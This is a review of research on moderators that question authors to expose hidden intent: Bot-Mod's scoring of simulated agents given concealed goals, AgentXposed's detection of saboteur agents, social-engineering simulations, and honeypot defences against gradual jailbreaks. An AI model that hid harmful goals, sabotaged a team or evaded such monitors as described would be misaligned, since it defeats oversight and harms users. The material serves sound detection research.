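After each probe, Bot-Mod adds up the probabilities of the four harmful intents. It stops when either this total or the probability of organic contribution reaches 98 per cent, or after three probes. It then flags the author if the harmful total is at least 50 per cent and reports the most probable harmful intent.

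### An invented case

Suppose a post gives a prior of 0.60 for organic contribution, 0.15 for narrative pushing, 0.10 each for promotion and elicitation, and 0.05 for spam. The author's first answer has a centred score of −0.03 for organic contribution, +0.05 for narrative pushing and 0 for the other three.

Multiplying by 15.4 and taking the exponential gives factors of 0.63, 2.16 and 1. The prior for organic contribution becomes 0.60 × 0.63, or 0.378, and the prior for narrative pushing becomes 0.15 × 2.16, or 0.324. The other three still total 0.25. Bot-Mod then divides each result by their sum, 0.952. The table shows what happens if the next two answers have the same scores.

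| | Organic | Narrative pushing | Other harmful intents | All harmful intents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post only | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| After one probe | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| After two probes | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.80 |
| After three probes | 0.08 | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.92 |

Bot-Mod runs out of probes at 92 per cent, short of the 98 per cent at which it would stop questioning. It still flags the author for narrative pushing because 92 per cent is above 50 per cent. It would have needed two more answers like these to reach 98 per cent.

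The three answers have identical scores, but the first multiplies the odds of harm by 2.3, the second by 2.6 and the third by 2.9. At the start, narrative pushing makes up only a small part of the total probability of harm, so the other harmful intents, which fit the answers less well, lower the multiplier. The calculation uses the weighted average for several harmful possibilities, and Bot-Mod updates the weights as the answers make some intents more likely than others.

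In tests on the communities that had supplied the training data, Bot-Mod used 2.85 probes on average and reached the 98 per cent stopping level in only 21 per cent of cases. In the rest, the final decision depended on whether the total was above or below 50 per cent when the probes ran out.

A moderator that can ask only a few questions could use them better than by stopping at a fixed level of confidence. *Optimal Stopping and Worker Selection in Crowdsourcing* (2017) studies a similar problem and derives a rule that uses the evidence so far and the number of observations made to decide both whether to stop and what to observe next. Suppose Bot-Mod puts the probability of an author's guilt at 95 per cent after two probes. The last answer would need a likelihood ratio of 19 in favour of innocence to change the verdict. Few answers are that strong, but Bot-Mod would still ask the question.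 It also uses its techniques in a fixed order, even when a different probe might better separate the intents that remain plausible. A more adaptive rule could save questions, but it might also make the questioning easier to predict.

### Where the calculation can mislead

Bot-Mod assumes that every author has one of its five intents. Its update depends only on the differences between the five scores, which is useful because anything that affects them all equally cancels out. A spelling mistake, for instance, may make an answer less probable under every intent. But an answer that fits all five intents badly can still produce a confident verdict. Centred scores of −0.50 for organic contribution and −0.42 for narrative pushing favour narrative pushing exactly as much as −0.03 and +0.05 do.

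An evader whose purpose isn't on the list could therefore get the wrong label or pass as sincere. Harmless authors can also be misclassified, because Bot-Mod describes a sincere agent as having no outside objective, and someone who posts about a charity run openly wants people to donate. Al-Lawati and colleagues acknowledge that the closed list is a limitation.

Bot-Mod also multiplies the evidence from the three answers as though the answers were independent. If all the answers in the invented case reflected a single feature of the author's style, the correct total would be 0.60, not 0.92. The fitting procedure doesn't guard against this, because Al-Lawati and colleagues chose β using predictions after one probe, never after all three. Bot-Mod can also undercount evidence, because it scores each answer without the author's earlier ones and so can't detect when two plausible answers contradict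 each other.

The test results suggest that Bot-Mod is overconfident. When it reached the 98 per cent level, it should have been right at least 98 per cent of the time, but Al-Lawati and colleagues found that it was right 93 per cent of the time. One possible reason is that the answers are related. Another is that spam made up about 11 per cent of the test items but less than 2 per cent of the training data. The stopping level doesn't guarantee a particular error rate, because the researchers chose the one of nine candidates with the best training score rather than deriving it from an error rate they were willing to accept.

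The probabilities also reflect how common harmful authors were in the training data, where they wrote 37 per cent of the items. If only 2 per cent of the authors on a platform were harmful, the 0.92 in the invented case would correspond to a probability of about 29 per cent, and even a total of 0.98 to only about 63 per cent. An operator could correct for this platform's lower rate by multiplying the starting odds of harm by about 0.035. It would need to know what share of the authors it questions are harmful, and the field studies of evasion contain no usable estimate of how common concealed intent is.

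## Simulation experiments that compare single-pass judgement with questioning

Bot-Mod's probabilities are overconfident, but it could still separate harmful authors from harmless ones better than a detector that only reads the post. Al-Lawati and colleagues tested this on posts and comments by language-model agents. They made the most direct comparison so far between questioning and single-pass judgement by including a version of Bot-Mod that asks no questions and decides from its prior alone. On their main measure, a composite F1, the full system scored 0.736 in communities it had been tuned on and 0.684 in new ones. The version without questions scored 0.610 and 0.604.

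### Agents with hidden goals

The test data, called Molt-Intent, imitate activity on Moltbook. The researchers collected real posts from seven of its communities, mostly about programming, trading and cryptocurrency. GPT-5 then wrote instructions for agents that would fit into each community, and each agent received one of Bot-Mod's five intents. For example, one agent might present a cryptocurrency exchange as the latest trend, while another might ask programmers for details of their setup that could expose passwords. GPT-5.1 checked that the instructions matched the intent and the community, and the researchers discarded any that it could not confirm.

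Qwen3, Mistral and Llama 3.1, all open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, played the agents. The agents wrote their own posts and commented on real Moltbook posts. Each item's label comes from the agent's instructions, so the researchers knew which agents were hiding something, as psychologists do in experiments where they tell participants to lie.

The questioning took place in a separate session. The agent's context contained its original instructions, a notice that a moderator was reviewing it, its post, and its answers to earlier probes. The agent answered each probe in at most 200 tokens.

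The composite score combines two tasks:

composite F1 = (F1 for harmful or harmless)^0.7 × (F1 for type of intent)^0.3

The second factor measures whether the detector named the right kind of harm, counting only the harmful agents it caught. An operator who only wants to know which posts to hold back can ignore it. The published recall, false-positive rate and precision together imply that roughly 43 per cent of the test items in familiar communities came from harmful agents. With that mixture, flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.61 on the first task, close to the 0.635 that Qwen3 scored with a single answer, even though Qwen3 was a far better detector.

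### Better separation, or more flags?

A detector that asks questions might score higher only because it flags more readily. To rule this out, one needs recall and the false-positive rate for both versions of Bot-Mod. Al-Lawati and colleagues give both rates for the full system. For the version without questions, recall follows from its F1 and false-positive rate:

recall = F1 × (1 + f × n/h) / (2 − F1)

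Here f is the false-positive rate, n is the number of harmless items, and h is the number of harmful items. The formula reproduces the full system's published recall of 67 per cent in familiar communities.

In those communities, questioning helped Bot-Mod catch more harmful agents, raising recall from about 53 to 67 per cent, but the false-positive rate also rose, from 6.6 to 9.1 per cent. In new communities, recall barely changed, ending at 58 per cent, but Bot-Mod wrongly flagged fewer harmless agents, with false positives falling from 12.2 to 7.0 per cent. Perhaps the moderator model misread unfamiliar communities and the answers corrected it, but nobody has tested that explanation.

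The table gives d′ for these and several other detectors. All the values are calculated from the rates and do not appear in the study. The researchers trained BERT on the labelled items. AgentXposed is another questioning detector.

| Detector | False positives, familiar (%) | d′, familiar | False positives, new (%) | d′, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer from Qwen3 | 5.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 | 1.4 |
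| Step-by-step reasoning | 6.1 | 1.4 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| BERT | 9.6 | 1.4 | 8.9 | 1.1 |
| Bot-Mod without questions | 6.6 | 1.6 | 12.2 | 1.3 |
| Bot-Mod | 9.1 | 1.8 | 7.0 | 1.7 |
| AgentXposed | 23.9 | 0.6 | 25.4 | 0.6 |

Bot-Mod separates the two groups better when it asks questions, by about 0.2 in familiar communities and 0.4 in new ones. Compared with a single answer from the same model, the gains are about 0.2 and 0.3, respectively. These are moderate improvements on a detector that was already fairly good.

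These gains can also be expressed as how informative the answers would have to be on their own. If the post and the answers were independent sources of evidence with normally distributed scores, the squares of their d′ values would add up. Going from 1.6 to 1.8 would then require answers with a d′ of about 0.8, and going from 1.3 to 1.7 would require about 1.1. These values match or exceed the d of 0.80 for the total number of details in the Amsterdam replication. The similarity may be a coincidence, since one experiment questioned people about a short alibi and the other questioned software about a post.

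Al-Lawati and colleagues adjusted Bot-Mod's threshold until it wrongly flagged as many harmless agents as each rival method did. When matched with a single Qwen3 answer, Bot-Mod caught 60 per cent of harmful agents in familiar communities, against 50 per cent for the single answer, and 66 per cent against 54 in new communities. It also beat every other method they compared this way, so a greater readiness to flag can't explain its advantage.

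The test probably understates how hard it is to catch the harmful agents that get past a filter. Bot-Mod is meant to question authors whose posts have already passed one, but a single reading caught about half the harmful items in familiar communities. If a platform used that single reading as its filter, the share of the harmful agents it missed that Bot-Mod then caught would matter more than Bot-Mod's overall recall. That recall implies a minimum share of at least 35 per cent in familiar communities and about 10 per cent in new ones, which assumes that Bot-Mod also catches everything the filter does. The true shares could be much higher if the two detectors catch fewer of the same agents.

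### Why short comments gain more

A post usually has several sentences, while a comment may be a single remark whose purpose depends on the surrounding discussion. Questions should therefore help more with comments. Al-Lawati and colleagues compared posts and comments in an earlier version of the study, which used a different design. The moderator model wrote its own questions, adapting each to the answers so far, and took a majority vote among its guesses about the intent. The test set also contained far less spam than the later one.

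The table shows the composite F1 averaged over the three models that played the agents. The version without questions used the earlier design's improved prompts but stopped after the initial judgement.

| | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Posts, familiar communities | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Comments, familiar communities | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Posts, new communities | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Comments, new communities | 0.57 | 0.61 |

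Questions raised the score more for comments than for posts in both familiar and new communities. The difference was clearest in new communities, where the score for comments rose and the score for posts barely changed. In familiar communities, the difference was small and varied with the model, and posts gained more when Qwen3 played the agents.

For those posts, the average F1 for classifying them as harmful or harmless rose from 0.72 to 0.77, but the score for naming the type of harm fell from 0.60 to 0.50, which cancelled the gain in the composite. A platform that removes all types of harmful posts in the same way would still have benefited from the questions, while one that handles spam and password theft differently might have been worse off.

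The earlier design also relied heavily on automated tuning. An AI coding agent ran 107 experiments on the moderator's prompts, questions and stopping rule, keeping changes that improved the training score. That score rose from 0.543 to 0.710, and the test score rose from 0.555 to 0.666. The smaller rise on test items suggests that some of the tuning was specific to the training data. One of the most useful changes was laying out the questions and answers more clearly for the model.

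The current design replaces adaptive questions with three fixed techniques. Bot-Mod always uses them in the same order, so an improvement after a particular probe in an ordinary run could come from the technique or just from having one more answer.

### The same answers, read differently

Al-Lawati and colleagues gave the same answers to an ordinary LLM judge, to separate the value of the answers from Bot-Mod's way of scoring them. The judge read the post, questions and answers and named the most likely intent. They repeated the comparison with Llama 3.1 and Mistral as the moderator, refitting Bot-Mod's constants for each. Each cell in the table below gives the result for familiar communities, then for new ones.

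| Moderator model | Composite F1, no questions | Composite F1, judge reads answers | Composite F1, Bot-Mod | Bot-Mod's false positives (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.610 / 0.604 | 0.655 / 0.661 | 0.736 / 0.684 | 9.1 / 7.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.517 / 0.516 | 0.620 / 0.627 | 0.681 / 0.665 | 26.7 / 24.4 |
| Mistral | 0.622 / 0.596 | 0.603 / 0.607 | 0.738 / 0.712 | 34.7 / 40.2 |

With Qwen3, the judge that simply read the answers achieved about a third of Bot-Mod's improvement in familiar communities and about 70 per cent of it in new ones. So the answers are useful to such a judge, but more useful in Bot-Mod's calculation. With Mistral, the judge did slightly worse in familiar communities than the version that had no answers.

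Part of Bot-Mod's lead over the judge may come from calibration rather than the scoring method. The researchers fitted Bot-Mod's constants to labelled training items, while the judge received only instructions. A judge tuned on the same items might close some of the gap.

The last column of the table shows the risk of choosing a moderator by F1. Mistral has the highest composite score in both settings, yet it wrongly flagged 40 per cent of harmless agents in new communities, compared with 7 per cent for Qwen3. Because the test set has a high share of harmful agents, the score understates the problem of these false alarms. An operator could raise Mistral's threshold, but would have to check how much recall fell.

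Al-Lawati and colleagues also added the answers to the input of their other single-pass methods. When Qwen3 gave a single verdict, composite F1 rose from 0.601 to 0.665 in familiar communities and from 0.600 to 0.658 in new ones. But the false-positive rate almost tripled in familiar communities, from 5.5 to 15.8 per cent, and doubled to 18.2 per cent in new ones. F1 also rose for step-by-step reasoning, while its false-positive rate increased to 24 per cent in familiar communities and 22 per cent in new ones. Self-criticism performed worse with the answers, flagging about 70 per cent of harmless agents.

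Ordinary judges thus seem to become more suspicious when they read an interrogation. Perhaps a harmless agent sounds defensive when it explains itself to a moderator, or the questions imply that something is wrong. Bot-Mod's scoring should be less prone to this, because an answer counts against an agent only if it fits a harmful goal better than a sincere one. The comparison omits recall for these expanded versions, so it is unclear how much of their higher F1 comes from better separation of harmful and harmless agents and how much from the extra flags.

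### AgentXposed on the same agents

Questioning does not guarantee better detection. *Who's the Mole?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduced AgentXposed, a method for finding saboteurs among language-model agents that work together on tasks. It infers personality scores from what an agent writes and looks for changes during questioning. Al-Lawati and colleagues reran it on Molt-Intent with Qwen3 as the judge, using the original instructions for scoring and questioning.

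AgentXposed caught 47 per cent of harmful agents in familiar communities and wrongly flagged 24 per cent of harmless ones. Its results in new communities were almost the same. Qwen3, judging in a single pass without asking questions, caught more harmful agents and wrongly flagged fewer harmless ones. At AgentXposed's false-positive rate, Bot-Mod would have caught about 80 per cent of harmful agents.

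This result is weak evidence against AgentXposed in the setting it was built for. Xie and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, and their detector could follow an agent through a joint discussion before questioning it. On Molt-Intent, the detector had one post or comment as its baseline, followed by three answers. Personality scores based on one short comment are likely to change once the author says more, whether or not the author is hiding a goal. Competitors also have less reason than a system's inventors to tune it carefully. The rerun flagged any agent whose scores changed by more than one point on average, and a different cut-off might have worked better.

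The extra turns do not explain why Bot-Mod works. Bot-Mod and the other detector both asked the same kinds of agents three questions in the same type of session, but the other detector did far worse than plain reading.

### Simulated recruiters and journalists

Al-Lawati and colleagues also tested Bot-Mod on conversations from SE-VSim, a simulator of private messages on a professional network such as LinkedIn. Kumarage, Johnson and colleagues (2025) introduced the simulator in *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations*. One language model plays a recruiter, a journalist or a funding agency, and another plays the recipient. In 900 of the 1,350 conversations, the sender's instructions include a hidden aim to extract personal, financial or patent information. In the other 450, the sender has the same role without that aim.

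The recipients had different personalities, such as unusually agreeable or anxious, and every conversation lasted ten turns. Kumarage and colleagues labelled each conversation according to the sender's instructions. Two people and GPT-4o-mini then rated how far each malicious sender had succeeded, and their ratings agreed well. Some senders gained the recipient's trust but obtained nothing sensitive, which made those conversations harder for existing detectors to recognise. Failed attempts were easier to recognise because the senders repeated their requests more openly.

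On this material Bot-Mod reached an F1 of 0.867, compared with 0.771 for zero-shot judgement, in which the moderator model decides from the messages with no examples or questions. The detectors that only read messages did no better when given a third one. This is the closest thing to a test of questioning the author against reading more messages, and questioning gave better results.

Reading a longer conversation can still help. Someone who intends to build trust first may write three pleasant messages and not ask for the patent details until the seventh. The third message then adds only more friendly material, while a later one might show whether the sender is a fraud. For this kind of fraud, the main advantage of a questioning detector may be that it can obtain evidence earlier, before the recipient has disclosed anything.

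The scores also look less impressive once the proportion of malicious cases is considered. If the test kept the original ratio of two malicious conversations to one harmless one, a detector that flagged every sender would have an F1 of 0.80, higher than the zero-shot judge's. Bot-Mod would still beat that detector, but by less than it beats the judge.

Kumarage and colleagues reported F1 scores for several detectors that read the conversations. A Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.41 without examples and 0.68 with two. Their own system, SE-OmniGuard, scored 0.82 by dividing the analysis among several models and giving them information about the recipient's personality. These scores can't be ranked against Bot-Mod's because the two studies used different data splits and moderator models. The simulator covers only three false identities, and Kumarage and colleagues warn that its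 language models may misrepresent how such attacks unfold.

### Thousands of questions for a few more catches

Bot-Mod makes about 18 calls to the moderator model for each item, while a plain judge makes one. On average, about 14 of these calls come from scoring every answer under each of the five intents. They take relatively little compute because the model reads an existing answer and generates no text. The additional calls don't explain the improvement, however. A majority vote given 18 calls and the same answers had a composite F1 of 0.666 in familiar communities, compared with 0.736 for Bot-Mod.

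The larger drawback appears when violations are rare. Suppose a platform checks 10,000 posts, of which 200 are harmful, and Bot-Mod performs as it did in familiar communities. These figures are calculated from the measured rates.

| | Harmful posts caught | Harmless posts flagged | Flags that are correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot-Mod without questions | 106 | 647 | 14 |
| Bot-Mod | 134 | 890 | 13 |

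Questioning finds 28 more harmful posts and flags 243 more harmless ones. Seven out of eight of all flags would be mistaken, and the share would be even higher among the additional ones. Questioning looks much better with the rates from new communities. It would catch 117 harmful posts and wrongly flag 688 harmless ones, about 500 fewer than without questions.

An operator could also use the improvement to catch more harmful posts without raising more false alarms. At the false-alarm rate of a single Qwen3 answer, both detectors would flag about 540 harmless posts in familiar communities, but Bot-Mod would catch 120 harmful posts instead of 100. To catch those extra 20, it would make about 180,000 model calls and ask authors, nearly all of them innocent, about 28,500 questions, which is more than 1,400 per extra catch. So much questioning is almost certainly not worthwhile for posts that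 praise a kettle, though it may be for fraud that empties bank accounts.

Al-Lawati and colleagues suggest that a platform could question only authors whose posts a lightweight classifier has flagged. This would avoid most of the computation if the classifier chose well. But posts with concealed intent tend to look harmless, so the classifier may miss the authors that questioning is meant to find. If the platform questioned everyone instead, an attacker could flood the site with borderline posts and use up the moderator's computing capacity.

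### What simulated authors leave out

Every author in these experiments was a language model following written instructions, whereas real agents on Moltbook may have several purposes or acquire new ones from what they read. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) describes earlier research in which activity and popularity on Moltbook were as unevenly distributed as in human communities. That similarity makes Moltbook a reasonable model for some questions about social networks, but it has little bearing on whether agents there answer a moderator as people would.

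The use of simulated authors matters more for Bot-Mod than for a simpler detector, because Bot-Mod's scoring depends on the moderator model's ability to predict what an author with a given goal would write. A language model can plausibly predict the words of another language model of similar size, and one of the three models playing the agents was also the moderator. A person who replies "my sister had one lol" may be so unlike the imagined agents that the five scores mean very little. None of the experiments included a human author, and none measured how many people would ignore the questions or leave.

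The tests also included no harm outside Bot-Mod's five categories, and they used few separate goals. The earlier version's familiar test set had 284 goals, of which 106 were harmful. Scores on that set usually changed by no more than 0.02 between repeated runs, but this is weak evidence of how Bot-Mod would do on a new collection of goals.

Model size could affect the result in either direction. Small agents may lie badly, which would make questioning look more effective than it is, while a small moderator may miss clues that a better one would notice. In the earlier design, agents played by Qwen3 were harder to detect than those played by Mistral or Llama 3.1, even though all three models are about the same size. The researchers think Qwen3 agents hide their purpose better. If so, the gain from questioning could shrink as agents improve, unless moderators improve at least as fast.

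SE-VSim provides outside data, but the group that developed Bot-Mod ran the test itself, and no independent replication appears to have been published. The group has released its code and data, so another team could repeat the comparison fairly cheaply with larger models. That team could also try the questions on human authors, which would be slower but more informative.

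## Tests of other detectors that use several turns

Besides Bot-Mod, researchers have tested multi-turn systems that read the conversation around a message, try to make a suspicious user or AI agent reveal their purpose, or ask a user to clarify a request before acting on it. Most of these systems protect chatbots or teams of AI agents, so their results apply only partly to moderating posts.

### Reading the surrounding conversation

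Most systems that detect toxic or hateful comments still judge each comment alone, according to *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026). Even a careful reader can misjudge a comment this way. For example, "Great argument!" looks like praise by itself but is probably sarcasm if the previous comment called someone stupid.

Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, measured how often context changes whether people judge a comment toxic. They gave 250 random comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages to two groups of paid annotators. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the previous comment and the title of the discussion. The majority verdict differed between the groups for 13 comments, or 5.2 per cent. The group with context judged nine of these toxic and four harmless.

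The changes matter because toxic comments were rare. The annotators with context found 16, and the annotators without it found only seven of those. If the verdicts with context are correct, people who read the comments alone had a recall of 44 per cent and wrongly flagged 4 of 234 harmless comments. Some of the changes may be ordinary disagreement, because the study did not measure how often two groups with the same information would differ. In a larger sample, though, annotators with context also found more toxic comments. They found 151 in 10,000, while annotators without context found 59 in another 10,000.

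Pavlopoulos and colleagues then tested whether seeing the previous comment also helps classifiers. The table shows the chance that each classifier ranked a toxic comment above a harmless one. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Classifier | Comment alone (%) | With the previous comment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, a small neural network | 56.4 | 58.0 |
| BERT, trained on the new comments | 73.5 | 73.5 or 74.5, depending on the design |
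| BERT, trained on a larger older collection | 78.1 | 81.7 |
| Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier | 79.3 | 81.9 |

The last two rows show the largest gains, but neither gain was statistically significant. When the researchers trained the first two classifiers on labels from annotators who saw no context, adding the previous comment slightly lowered the scores.

Pavlopoulos and colleagues think that context made little difference because few comments depend on it, so classifiers get little practice at using it and misjudging those comments barely lowers their scores. The point about practice is convincing, since the new training data contained only about 90 toxic comments. The point about scores is less convincing, because more than half of the toxic comments in the small sample depended on context. Each test also included only about 30 toxic comments, too few to detect a modest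 improvement reliably. The experiment shows that these classifiers did not learn to use context, but context could still be useful.

Later studies found that context helped in some cases. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021) reports that Perspective made larger errors on posts whose toxicity depended more on the previous post, and suggests that any benefit from context may be visible only on such posts. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reviews several earlier experiments. In one, adding news titles and earlier comments raised F1 by 2 points for detecting hateful comments and by 6 points for classifying the kind of hate. In others, context did not help or made results worse, apparently because irrelevant context interferes with classification.

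LLMs can use the context of a conversation without special training. *Words Like Knives* (2025) tested how well three language models judged a single turn with and without the full conversation. All three did significantly better with it, though F1 across the study's conditions was only 38 to 53 per cent on a task with four possible labels.

The same experiment added a backstory about the speakers' relationship, which helped less reliably. A backstory that pointed clearly towards harm improved detection, but some others led models to excuse harmful remarks, perhaps because the models took emotional difficulties as a justification. This matters for questioning because authors choose what to tell a moderator, and their answers are also a kind of backstory.

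The effect of context on false positives is less clear. *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages* (2025) gave several models a two-sentence description of the video that people were commenting on. Recall rose by 12 percentage points on average and F1 by up to 10 points. But GPT-4.1 without the description had the lowest false-positive rate, 3.9 per cent, and the researchers prefer that version where false alarms are unacceptable.

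Some of the higher recall could therefore come from the detector flagging more readily. For example, if recall rose from 70 to 82 per cent while the false-positive rate rose from 3.9 to about 8.5 per cent, the detector would be no better at telling apart what it should and shouldn't flag. The descriptions were also written by hand, so a platform would need another way to produce them.

In longer conversations, the model also has to find the harmful part. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) asked models to pick out harmful sentences from numbered lists of increasing length. Qwen-2.5 had better recall on short lists, but Mistral was slightly steadier as the lists grew. An operator who compared the two on short examples could therefore pick the wrong one for long conversations.

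All these experiments concern toxicity, hate or hostile language, where the earlier turns help a reader interpret words already in the text. When an author conceals their intent, the earlier turns may not reveal it, and in the simulated recruiter conversations reading an extra message did not help.

### Watching an agent for changes

A detector can also compare how a person or program behaves now with how they behaved before. AgentXposed does this for teams of language-model agents. It did badly when the Bot-Mod group reran it on single posts and comments, but Xie and colleagues designed it for longer discussions and got better results on those.

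AgentXposed uses HEXACO, a model of personality with six traits. One of these, honesty-humility, is the reason for the choice, because psychologists have linked it to deceptive and exploitative behaviour. The detector works in three stages:

1. It estimates a baseline score from 1 to 10 for each trait, using the agent's publicly stated role and its early messages. The agent doesn't fill in a questionnaire.
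2. As the discussion continues, a language model updates the scores. AgentXposed averages the size of the changes over the six traits and moves to the next stage if the average is above 1.
3. It asks follow-up questions written for that agent, adapts each one to the previous answer, and scores the agent again. The final decision depends on how far the scores have moved from the baseline.

Suppose an agent's honesty-humility score falls from 7 to 4 and its other five scores change by 1, 2, 0, 1 and 1 points. The average change is 1.33, so AgentXposed would question the agent. The questions are adapted from the Reid technique but apply pressure indirectly, without accusing the agent.

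Xie and colleagues tested the detector on logs of agents answering multiple-choice questions, with one saboteur hidden in each team. The ranges in the table cover three ways of organising a team.

| What the saboteur did | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Argued for an inferior answer | 81.1–83.8 | 73.8–77.5 |
| Shifted the team to a different problem | 77.5–78.9 | 66.3–70.0 |
| Introduced false information | 76.8–79.4 | 66.3–67.5 |
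| Delayed the work | 75.0–78.5 | 56.3–63.8 |

These percentages are exactly what tests with 80 saboteurs each would give if AgentXposed caught 45 to 62 of them and wrongly flagged 12 to 16 harmless agents. The results do not include the number of harmless agents, so the false-positive rate is unknown. With two harmless agents per saboteur, the rate would be about 8 to 10 per cent and d′ about 1.5 to 2.2. With one, d′ would be about 1.1 to 1.8. Either would be far better than the d′ of 0.6 in the rerun.

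Two simpler kinds of attack were much easier to detect. In one, the agent confidently stated invented facts, and in the other it had an openly manipulative personality. In centrally organised teams, F1 was above 89 per cent for both. Saboteurs who only wasted time were the hardest to catch, because their contributions read like those of a conscientious colleague.

F1 was between 2 and 12 points higher with the HEXACO personality model than with the Myers-Briggs types, and usually lower still with the Big Five traits. The published comparisons do not include a version of AgentXposed without its final questions, so it is unclear whether the questions added anything to what the detector had already gathered from the discussion.

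Looking for change can also miss an agent that behaves in the same slightly dishonest way from its first message, because its baseline is already dishonest and its scores may not change. The method is therefore a poor fit for the kettle promoter, who may have opened his account to promote kettles. It seems better suited to an established account that someone has bought or taken over, though nobody has tested it on one.

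Xie and colleagues also compared removing a saboteur, an agent that argues for inferior answers, with keeping it on the team and reminding it of its role over several turns. Removal raised the team's accuracy by about 10 percentage points on several tests of knowledge and arithmetic. On a programming test, removal lowered accuracy, perhaps because the team lost a worker, while reminders raised it by 2 to 4 points. About one in five flags fell on a harmless agent, and reminding such an agent does less damage than removing it.

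### Honeypots for chatbot users

AgentXposed uses questions about what an agent has already done, while a honeypot is designed to influence what the user does next. The term "honeypot" comes from computer security, where defenders set up a harmless system that looks vulnerable and watch who attacks it.

Wu, Wang and Liao (2025), in *Active Honeypot Guardrail System*, applied the idea to chatbots. Their system tries to detect users who begin with innocent questions and gradually approach a prohibited subject. The chatbot gives its ordinary safe answer, and a second model adds a follow-up question that seems to offer to go further into the subject. They trained this second model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, on user messages paired with questions that probe for dangerous intent. A filter removes any usable dangerous detail from the chatbot's answer, and another language model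 judges whether the user's messages have become dangerous.

A user with an ordinary interest should be able to treat the follow-up question as a normal clarification or ignore it, while a user seeking prohibited material should have a reason to accept the offer. If so, the next message has the high likelihood ratio that a questioning detector needs.

Wu and colleagues report that their system defended successfully against 98.05 per cent of attacks, compared with 19.96 per cent for GPT-4o alone. As they acknowledge, every conversation in the test was an attack, so the 98.05 per cent is a recall, and a system that blocked everyone would have scored 100 per cent. They also say that this version of the work reports no large-scale measurements. They nevertheless write in their summary that the system preserves the experience of harmless users, which this test could not show.

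The test also can't show whether the bait worked. The full system had a filter and a judge as well as the bait, while GPT-4o had only its own safeguards. A fairer comparison would have kept the filter and the judge and removed only the follow-up questions. The study also includes a score for how well the bait attracted users, which averaged 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. The study defines 0 as the user clearly taking the bait, which would make this an excellent result. But the name "attractiveness score" suggests that a higher score is better, which would mean that hardly anyone took the bait.

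*HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which describes a more elaborate honeypot, did include harmless conversations in its tests. The defence uses four cooperating models. One delays suspicious users with vague replies, one gives them answers that seem useful but aren't, one records the attack, and one coordinates the others. The system is mainly meant to waste an attacker's time, but it also uses the conversation to judge whether the user is malicious. In one worked example, its estimate of that probability rose from 9 to 34 to 55 per cent over three messages. The paper gives no matching example of an innocent user asking about the same subject, whose score might also have risen.

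Li, Lin and colleagues wrote 100 attack conversations of 3 to 10 turns and used them to compare HoneyTrap with four other defences. The table shows how many attacks succeeded, calculated from the published rates for seven types of attack.

| Protected model | HoneyTrap | Best of the other defences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6 | 9 |
| GPT-4 | 6 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 12 | 23 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10 | 25 |

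HoneyTrap did clearly better on Gemini and probably on Llama. On the GPT models, the differences were three and two conversations and could easily be chance, although the study reports them as reductions of 44 and 52 per cent in the average success rate. All four models are several generations old, and a newer one might need less protection or give more convincing false leads.

By the study's measure, HoneyTrap misled between 53 and 67 per cent of attackers on average, depending on the model. Language models rated how misleading the replies looked, so the figure doesn't show whether attackers believed them.

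The 100 harmless conversations covered tasks such as writing, mathematics and programming. With HoneyTrap, the models' average helpfulness scores were between 7.06 and 8.39, apparently out of 10. Li, Lin and colleagues call these comparable to the models' normal abilities, but don't give scores for the same models without HoneyTrap. The tasks were also too innocent to test the main risk, which is that a harmless user triggers a honeypot and unknowingly gets deliberately useless answers. A nurse who asks about overdoses might trigger one, but someone who asks for help with a maths problem is unlikely to.

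Honest users also wait longer. Each reply took 1.2 to 1.5 seconds to pass through the system, and the number of requests it could process per second fell by about a fifth. The researchers treat delay as part of the defence because it takes up attackers' time, but the published figures don't separate attackers' delays from other users'.

Honeypots depend on the user wanting something more from the system. A person trying to get prohibited material from a chatbot has to continue the conversation, and each new message can reveal his intent. A kettle promoter only wants the moderator to approve his post, so a tempting follow-up question offers him nothing. A honeypot might work better against a fraudster in private messages, where a decoy account could appear willing to share personal details. It would also raise the question of how far a platform may tempt its users before penalizing them for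 how they respond.

### Asking for clarification

A more open approach is to tell the user that the request is unclear and ask what it is for. Chatbot designers can request this behaviour in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested whether such instructions make a model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or only change how readily it refuses.

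They wrote 72 system prompts in eight groups, each with a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or clarifying unclear ones. Within each group, some prompts were vague, some gave explicit conditions, and some added instructions for doubtful cases. Thirteen models then responded to the same requests under each prompt.

The researchers calculated d′ from refusals, so recall here is the share of unsafe requests that the model refused. They also calculated the response criterion, c, which measures readiness to refuse:

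c = −½ × [z(recall) + z(false-positive rate)]

A lower c means the model refuses more requests, both safe and unsafe. The average c was 0.30 under prompts that prioritized refusing and 0.55 under prompts that prioritized answering. All 13 models moved in this direction. More explicit prompts also lowered c, from 0.51 for vague prompts to 0.36 for those with rules for doubtful cases, while d′ hardly changed. For a model with these average values, the change would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 75 to 80 per cent and refusals of safe ones from about 4.6 to 5.8 per cent.

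Average discriminability (d′) was slightly lower under prompts to ask for clarification (2.28) than under prompts to answer directly (2.46). The difference was statistically significant. The share of replies that asked for clarification rose to 47.4 per cent, from 32.3 per cent under all other kinds of prompt.
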